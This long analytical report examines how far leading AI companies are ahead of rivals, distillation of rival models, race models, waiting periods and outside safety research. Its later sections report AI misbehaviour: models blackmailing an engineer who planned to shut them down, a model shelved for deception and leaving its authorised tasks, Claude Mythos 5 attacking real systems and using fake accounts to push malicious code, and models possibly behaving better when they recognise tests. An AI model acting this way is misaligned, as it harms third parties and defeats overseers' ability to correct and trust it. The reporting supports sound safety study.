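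The comparison covers only what closed models could do by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not predict whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but well behind the strongest closed American models. The later estimate of six to seven months, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, uses different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened since July.

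Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They measure how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of an era. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six. Only the 4.8-month figure is close to half of 8.5, and a trend based on three eras could easily break in the fourth.

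Rivals can take less time to match each new model without narrowing the overall gap, provided the leaders release new models more often. While rivals are catching up with the first model of an era, the leaders are releasing better ones.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates count from the day a company releases a model, but the company has usually had it for some time before then. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Measured from the end of training for both models, the gap was about 21 months, minus the time DeepSeek had its own model before releasing it.

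The delay before release seems shorter now. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, it held the model for 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5. That is still nearly as long as the four-month gap on Epoch AI's index. A fair comparison would also have to count how long Chinese companies hold their models before release, which outsiders rarely know.

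Epoch AI scores only models with enough public results, so its figures leave out the most capable models that leading companies sometimes hold back for reasons of safety, cost or competition. This makes the gap look smaller than it is. The bias would grow if a company with a comfortable lead used its best model only for its own research.

The gaps also measure only how long open-weight models took to reach abilities that closed models already had. Nobody can know how long rivals will need to match the leader's newest model until they have done it.

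### How methods leak

Much of what a company knows is in its employees' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts in AI and security how an outsider might obtain algorithmic insights, and listed 44 ways, from hacking to bribery. The experts worried most about people. Employees can give away a method in a casual conversation, at a conference or after moving to another company. The experts judged that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use some routes, including careless former employees and exposed passwords. The study collected opinions about what could happen and did not count actual leaks.

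A valuable method can be simple. Someone could learn the transformer's central idea by overhearing a phone call, so a company cannot guard only its largest files. The main defence in the RAND report is to divide knowledge so that few people know the whole of any method. At the strictest levels, a company would also need isolated buildings and close vetting, and would have to limit its researchers' travel and remote work. These measures slow research, so a company that adopted them might lose some of the lead it was trying to protect.

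Rivals can also learn a lot without a leak. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, because once one company shows that something is possible, others work hard to do it too. The condenser that Robison's acquaintance sketched in Russia never became an engine, but AI companies can act on a hint much faster because they already have the computers, data and engineers to test it.

Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, while the leading companies hire from universities and weaker competitors. New researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the richer companies probably gain more from these moves. DeepSeek has also published several of its efficiency methods, which American companies can adopt without revealing anything in return.

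In *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company employees he asked gave a similar answer. Most outsiders are further behind than Buck, who hears industry rumours and often talks to company researchers. He was also judging what would help him make AI go well, not what would help a competitor train a better model.

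Buck's examples show that the companies' secrets used to last longer. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data, before Google DeepMind published them. He thinks that companies now have few secrets this important, partly because competition makes them release models sooner. He expects them to become more secretive again if one company pulls clearly ahead.

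### Learning from a rival's answers

A rival can distill a stronger model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This requires no leak, because the leading company itself supplies the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model is disputed.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, starting two months after Anthropic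 publicly accused the other three companies.

The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say that it greatly shortens development. They also say the companies hide behind resellers known as "transfer stations". They advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

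The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek may have used them later, for newer versions of its models. The mistake does not disprove the general charge, which Anthropic's account records support, but it is a reason not to rely on the agencies' word alone for how much distillation contributed.

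The most striking case is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one illicit distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, which may be the same one. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their tests, although they prefer Fable for their daily work.

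That preference may reflect a limit of distillation, which passes on some abilities better than others. In a comparison by Epoch AI, a distilled model about a fifth the size of DeepSeek-R1 scored 93 per cent on a mathematics test, against 97 for R1, but 49 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 72. A model also needs to train on its own attempts to become good at reasoning, so a rival still has to pay for that training.

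### Secrecy or computing power?

Epoch AI considers three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might catch up. It could invent better methods, but the leaders have more researchers and can run more experiments. It could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders copy too, and a new training run may take three months even when the company knows exactly what to do. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training, which suggests that companies that copy still need to do expensive research. The third way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is the only one of the three that clearly helps the company with less computing power more than the leaders, and Epoch AI weakly guesses that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it.

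A rough calculation puts these effects on the same scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year while algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Together they multiply "effective" computing power by about 15 a year. Suppose a model's ability depends only on that total. A rival's lag then depends on its disadvantage as follows:

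| The rival's position | Shortfall in effective computing power | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Same computing power, methods 2.5 months old | 1.3 times | 1 month |
| Same computing power, methods a year old | 3 times | 5 months |
| A tenth of the computing power, same methods | 10 times | 10 months |
| A tenth of the computing power, same methods, and distillation that triples efficiency | 3.3 times | 5 months |

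A tenfold difference in computing power would produce about the measured gaps of roughly four to ten months, even if companies kept no secrets. Methods ten months to two years out of date would produce the same gaps, so identifying the main cause requires an estimate of how old rivals' methods are. The quick spread of reasoning models suggests that important methods reach other companies in less than a year, and therefore that computing power is the larger cause.

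Methods do not stay secret for long, but two comparisons show that they matter. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, nearly matched GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Ordinary progress in algorithms would have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of less than two in that time, so distillation or unusually good engineering must have accounted for most of the remaining savings. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with more than seven times the computing power of GPT-5 but scored slightly lower. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to reverse both comparisons.

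Buck and Anders point out that distillation also hides some of the difference in methods, because a company can have a model that performs almost as well as the leader's without knowing how to build one from scratch. It then depends on continued access to the leader's answers, which the leader can try to cut off. If the leader succeeded, a rival with a tenth of the computing power would fall from five months behind to ten in the calculation above. Restricting access to the best models may therefore add more to a lead than hiding the methods used to build them.

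## Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people think AI is safer when the leading company has a wide lead. If a new model deceives its testers or proves too good at hacking, they argue, the leader can spend months fixing it and still be first. A leader whose rival is only weeks behind would lose its place by taking that long, perhaps to a less careful company.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to countries in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, after a period in which AI systems do AI research. If the United States went through that period one or two years ahead of China, he wrote, it would have "a reasonable margin to get safety right". With a lead of one or two months, it would have no room for safety. He therefore wanted AI companies to guard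 their methods like military secrets, with vetted staff, isolated data centres and help from the government. He thought it worth slowing American research by a tenth to stop China from stealing all of it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to gain time by slowing down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment, making AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares looking for those dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

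His plan still relies on a lead, because China might not slow down too. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks Anthropic can raise other companies' safety standards more easily when it is ahead of them, though he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

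### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the trade-off between speed and safety as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

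Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, the enmity is 1, and both teams know all this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.9. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would then have almost a one in five chance of winning without a disaster, which is better than losing, since it gets nothing if it loses. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3, because the follower would then have to drop every precaution just to tie. At that safety level, the leader wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

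In this model, a lead does give the leader time for safety. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a limit of 1. If all the precautions would take six months and the lead is four months, a leader facing an enmity of 1 takes two thirds of them. At an enmity of 0.5 it takes them all, so reducing hostility can help as much as lengthening the lead.

The result depends on what the teams know. If the maximum capability is 2 and each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half its capability. The stronger team in the example then chooses 0.7 and still wins, and the risk falls from 70 to 30 per cent. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners improves their chances of winning too little to be worth the danger.

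With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6, however, knowing the rival's position helps. The leader sees that it is 1.2 ahead and takes every precaution, whereas in ignorance of its rival it would have accepted a 10 per cent risk. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities up to 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
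|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the two-team cases, the risk is higher when the teams know each other's positions, but the model doesn't always give this result. If maximum capability is only 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more than skill, and enmity is also 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when the teams know everything and 78 per cent when each knows only its own capability.

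The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. A team's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where d is its advantage in score and m measures how decisive the race is. A team with an advantage of 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if m is 10. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that sharing information about capabilities raises the risk only when the race is highly decisive. In other races, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm when rivals discover that they are close.

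Secrecy can be dangerous too, because rivals may race against an opponent who is further behind than they think. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. By contrast, Aschenbrenner thinks a few months' lead in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage. If he is right, rivals who know they are close will take the greatest risks.

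Other models give mixed support to the idea that a wider lead is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite one, by Eoghan Stafford and others, in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mutual pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. If both are confident that it is possible and neither fears a catastrophe enough, the laggard becomes desperate.

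### How long have companies waited?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so the setback probably delayed OpenAI by a month or two.

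OpenAI did not have a comfortable lead, since it had been about level with Google early in the year. The case therefore suggests that a company can accept a short delay without a clear lead, at least when it finds a fault in the model. Safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason for the delay, since customers don't want a deceptive model either.

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, also says that the company recently paused the release of new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. According to Johnson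 (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic limited its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

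Two analyses estimate how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median delays based on the AI Futures Project's forecasting. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model of AI progress, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

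| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research: about 2 weeks; AI that does nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks; superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | The same milestones: about 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months; 126 days (60-day wait only) |

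A wait that applies to each new model can delay progress by more than its own length. But the delays don't simply add up, because researchers keep working with the last model that has completed its wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short and supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, more than twice the delay in the model.

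The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic continues its research in the meantime and can use any discoveries in the later training run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, Anthropic would give up little for six weeks of extra security work if it lost only a few days of progress.

### Is the lead long enough?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Epoch AI's gap for open-weight models is shorter, at four months.

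If the modelled delays are right, a company that adopted the 60-day wait alone would lose about four months, enough to use up its whole lead over most American rivals. The 14-day wait would set it back about five weeks, or two fifths of a three-month lead, which a company might accept. So companies can probably manage short waits alone, but waits as long as Amodei proposes need a law or an agreement that also binds their competitors.

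A law that applied to every American company would not change which of them is ahead. It would still use up four months of their 6- to 12-month lead over China, leaving two to eight months. The remaining lead could be a little shorter or longer, depending on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, which means training on the answers of other companies' models. If American companies released their models later, rivals that distill them would have to wait, so the delay would slow some of the followers too.

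None of this provides the year or two that Aschenbrenner and Amodei say they want. A 14-day wait after every major model delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days for each day of waiting, but a 60-day wait delays it by only 2.1. A one-year delay would therefore take a wait of nearly six months or more after each model. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years. Because the American lead is far shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause its AI research and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

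### The misuse window

A lead can also protect the public from people who misuse AI. During the misuse window, the time before open-weight models match a closed model's dangerous capabilities, defenders can find and fix the weaknesses that attackers will soon be able to exploit.

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), Anthropic discovered in March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack as well as a national government. In April it announced Project Glasswing, an effort to head off a cybersecurity crisis. If open-weight models caught up with Mythos in the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured for cyber skills, the time for that effort, counted from April, ran out in October or November.

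Defenders have to both make and distribute their repairs in that time. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can work out a flaw from its published fix, so slow updates help them. A six-month window is much less useful to an organisation that takes five months to install an update.

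In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The timing is consistent with open models catching up, but it doesn't show that this caused the rise. Resold access also lets attackers use a closed model without waiting for open models to match it, so a company's lead over open-weight models doesn't protect against such attacks. The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

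In December Anthropic and OpenAI used their lead differently, by withholding the details of a discovery. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that, while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

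Secrecy helps here because publishing the method would let attackers use it before anyone could change their systems. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, even if the method stays secret. The companies have given themselves up to seven months to switch, about as long as the cyber gap that Epoch AI measured. Many other organisations will probably need longer, and they will have to start without knowing which of their systems are weak.

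### Would the leader spend its time on safety?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gives up its whole lead for safety because winning by a wider margin earns it nothing. A real company gains customers, revenue and staff by pulling further ahead. It can also use an unreleased model to do more research. A 14-day wait would cover only about an eighth of the 114 days that Anthropic probably held its Mythos model before releasing Claude Fable 5. A company that holds back a model for safety tests while using it to design the next one may be lengthening its lead.

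Moving people is better evidence of a change in priorities. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment. While the transfer lasts, those people can't work on making the next model more capable.

Critics also object that the effort to stay ahead makes everyone go faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race and gives up some safety for speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety draws others into both races, and that the safety standard it sets is far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals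 from second place.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post makes the case for staying in the race anyway. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if a careful company moves quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. Dropping out then looks like a bad bet. But a careful company with a one in four chance of being first raises the overall odds only from 60 to 65 per cent. If its presence makes everyone hurry enough to lower each company's odds by 5 points, that gain disappears. The disagreement between Amodei and his critics depends largely on the size of this effect, which nobody has measured.

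An experiment gives some reason to think that falling behind encourages unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate money, but raised the player's own risk of disaster, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind also played a part. A wide lead might therefore calm the leader but make the follower more reckless. Company boards may behave differently from volunteers in a game, and an AI disaster would also harm people who had not taken the risk.

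### Can outsiders check?

Measurements of the lead exclude models that companies have not released. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre, told the US Senate that companies decide what to reveal about the speed of progress, and when. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she recommends disclosing test results and data on how much companies use AI in their own research. She thinks companies could do this without damaging their competitiveness.

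Outsiders have the same trouble checking a delay. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. A second reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause, but that depends on someone being willing to speak out.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a partial solution. Whenever a company saves a version of a model during training, it would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at ten and perhaps rising to ninety. The hash would let the auditor confirm later which version the company had tested and when the wait began, without seeing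 the weights. It could not show that nobody had used the model early, so someone would still need to watch what the company did with it.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access to its models similar to what its employees have. If other companies did the same, evaluators could discover how far apart the companies are. It is less clear that evaluators should tell the companies, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, learning the size of the gap calms distant rivals but leads close ones to cut corners, and the leading American companies are close.

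## Does secrecy slow safety research?

The secrecy that protects a company's lead can leave outside researchers with little to study. How much that matters depends on what the company hides. A trick that makes training cheaper is valuable to rivals but little help to someone studying why a model deceives people. That researcher may learn a great deal from a record of how a model misbehaved in a test, which may be of little use to rivals.

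### Four kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a company can be open about some things and closed about others, and that these choices have different and sometimes opposite effects. The table applies his reasoning to four things that AI companies choose whether to share.

| What a company shares | Likely effect on the race | Likely effect on safety work |
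|---|---|---|
| Scientific results and algorithms | Rivals catch up, so the leader has less room to pause | Outsiders understand the systems better, but capabilities also advance faster |
| Code or model weights | The same, and the company cannot take them back | Outsiders can examine and alter the system itself |
| Safety techniques | Small, unless the technique also makes models more capable | Every developer can use the technique and look for its faults |
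| Capabilities and incidents | Mixed, since rivals who learn that they are close may hurry | Governments and researchers learn which dangers to prepare for |

Bostrom worries mainly that sharing science and code lets rivals catch up, which removes the lead that would let a company pause. The more rivals are close behind, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without adequate controls. He also expected general openness to speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety researchers would share most of their work anyway.

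But Bostrom also gave two reasons why outsiders might help safety more than capability. Developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get constant feedback on whether a model works and much less on whether it is safe. Safety also benefits everyone, so people with no stake in the company are more likely to work on it than on improving its product. This second argument reverses for an unusually careful company, because outsiders might dilute its safety efforts. He concluded that companies should share safety techniques if doing so does not reveal too much else.

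### What outsiders don't know

Buck and Anders rank what a researcher would learn by joining a frontier AI company. They put first the details of how the company does safety training, which problems come up and how it fixes them. Their main example is character training, which gives a model consistent values and a consistent manner. Companies have published very little about it. Knowledge of what unreleased models can do comes second, and algorithms come last. Buck thinks that none of the published changes in model design since GPT-1 matters for understanding alignment.

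This ranking is partly hopeful, because the secrets that best protect a lead are mostly not the ones that safety researchers miss most. It also weakens one of Bostrom's arguments. He assumed that safety work would be fairly open whatever companies did, but they now seem to keep the details of safety training secret.

Buck still thinks he knows enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions, but he expects that to change if AI starts to speed up AI research. A California law, SB-53, already provides one check by requiring companies to report to the state's emergency office every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

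Outsiders can also have trouble studying models that are on sale. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Fable 5. Professional testers could not readily tell whether the full model or a weaker one was answering. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of falling back to the weaker model was 100 per cent.

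Measures against distillation can cause similar problems. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models, and dropped it after researchers objected. A safety researcher who sends a model thousands of systematic questions looks much like someone distilling it. If a company secretly degraded that researcher's answers, the results would reflect the defence rather than the model's normal behaviour.

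### The transparency index

The broadest measure of what companies disclose is an annual index, led by Stanford University researchers, that scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41, which is 4 points above the first edition's average in 2023.

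The fall comes partly from changes in the scoring. The researchers replaced some indicators, made others stricter and added four companies. A developer's blog post, *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, gives scores for two of the newcomers, 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba. Even if the other two, xAI and Midjourney, had scored nothing, the remaining nine companies would have averaged only about 52, so the newcomers cannot account for the whole drop. The stricter indicators might account for the rest, but they are less likely to explain all of Meta's fall from 60 to 31, which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counts as a significant loss of transparency.

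The same blog post gives IBM a score of 95, while the other twelve companies average about 36. Stanford HAI concludes that a company's score depends mainly on how much it cares about transparency, because there is no industry-wide pressure.

A company can publish a model's weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do, and still say little about how it made the model. The index counts disclosures, whereas *Lean's Engine Reporter* measured how well each engine worked, so a company could score well on the index and still sell a model that behaves badly.

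### What companies publish and what others do with it

Companies do publish some of their safety methods. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced this behaviour.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 per cent. Conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing the dilemma worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. Because these conversations were less like the test, the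 model is more likely to have learned something general from them.

Two months later, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the lesson on small open-weight Qwen models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a model on maths problems with the final answer in a box, then checked whether it would box its answers to other kinds of question. It did so 10.3 per cent of the time after training on examples alone, and 94.5 per cent when a sentence stating the rule came before each boxed answer. But an irrelevant sentence that never mentioned boxes raised the rate to 62.5 per cent, which they could not explain. Much of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with stating the rule. They also found that later, harmless training could erase alignment behaviour from a larger Qwen model, whereas Anthropic had reported that its improvements survived later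 training.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the idea more severely. They taught five rules to three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. One version was given no reasons for the rules, one was told they were binding, and one was given a value behind them. They then rewarded these models and the original for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8 to 82 per cent. The models that had learned the rules had reached 60 per cent by then, and had roughly caught up by step 120.

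Giving reasons made little difference, but the rules did change how the models justified their harmful answers. Before 92 per cent of those answers, the models reasoned that the rules did not apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34 per cent of its harmful answers.

Roger works at Anthropic, so the research was not purely outside work. A company also wouldn't reward rule-breaking on purpose, though a badly designed training task can do so by accident. The experiments identify conditions in which the method in *Teaching Claude Why* may fail, but they don't refute that work, which concerned much larger models. Nobody could have looked for those conditions so soon if Anthropic had kept the method to itself.

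Anthropic has also published accounts of its models' failures. In September 2026 it released *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July the company had said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation.

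The September assessment withdrew that explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that they were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic published the transcript so others could check its analysis.

Two outside papers soon used the assessment. *Deviant Machines* (2026) treats the incidents as a case study in containing AI systems, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) uses them as an example of how a model's stated reasons can differ from its internal state. Both papers rely on Anthropic for the facts.

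### Outsiders with access

The UK's AISI could do more because Mythos 5 had also misbehaved in AISI's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

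AISI and Anthropic investigated separately but published together. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models recognised that they were being tested.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes an AISI experiment in which models had to investigate whether the developer was a real person. Mythos 5 decided in every run that the developer was simulated, while other models often decided otherwise. The investigators admit that the experiment was itself a simulation, so it is unclear what a sensible model should have concluded. If readers had only Anthropic's assessment, they would have seen one explanation for the improvement and not known that it was disputed.

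The terms of access vary a good deal. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of the August 2026 report using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For a second review, their organisation, METR, had far more private data and the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

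In that second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Arrangements like these come close to what Bostrom recommended, because outsiders contribute their judgement without rivals getting the model. But the company chooses the outsiders and can end the arrangement.

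### What open-weight models can and can't show

Researchers who don't need anyone's permission work mostly on open-weight models. Customers of a closed model see only its answers, while someone with the weights can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it and compare the results, and keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the experiment.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude inspected the weights of two models without being able to run either. The experimenter had trained one to answer correctly and its twin to agree with whatever answer the user suggested. Claude identified the agreeing model in all six attempts, which guessing would do one time in 64. OpenAI's Astra failed in all four of its attempts. The test was easier than a real audit, because an auditor rarely has a correctly trained twin for comparison.

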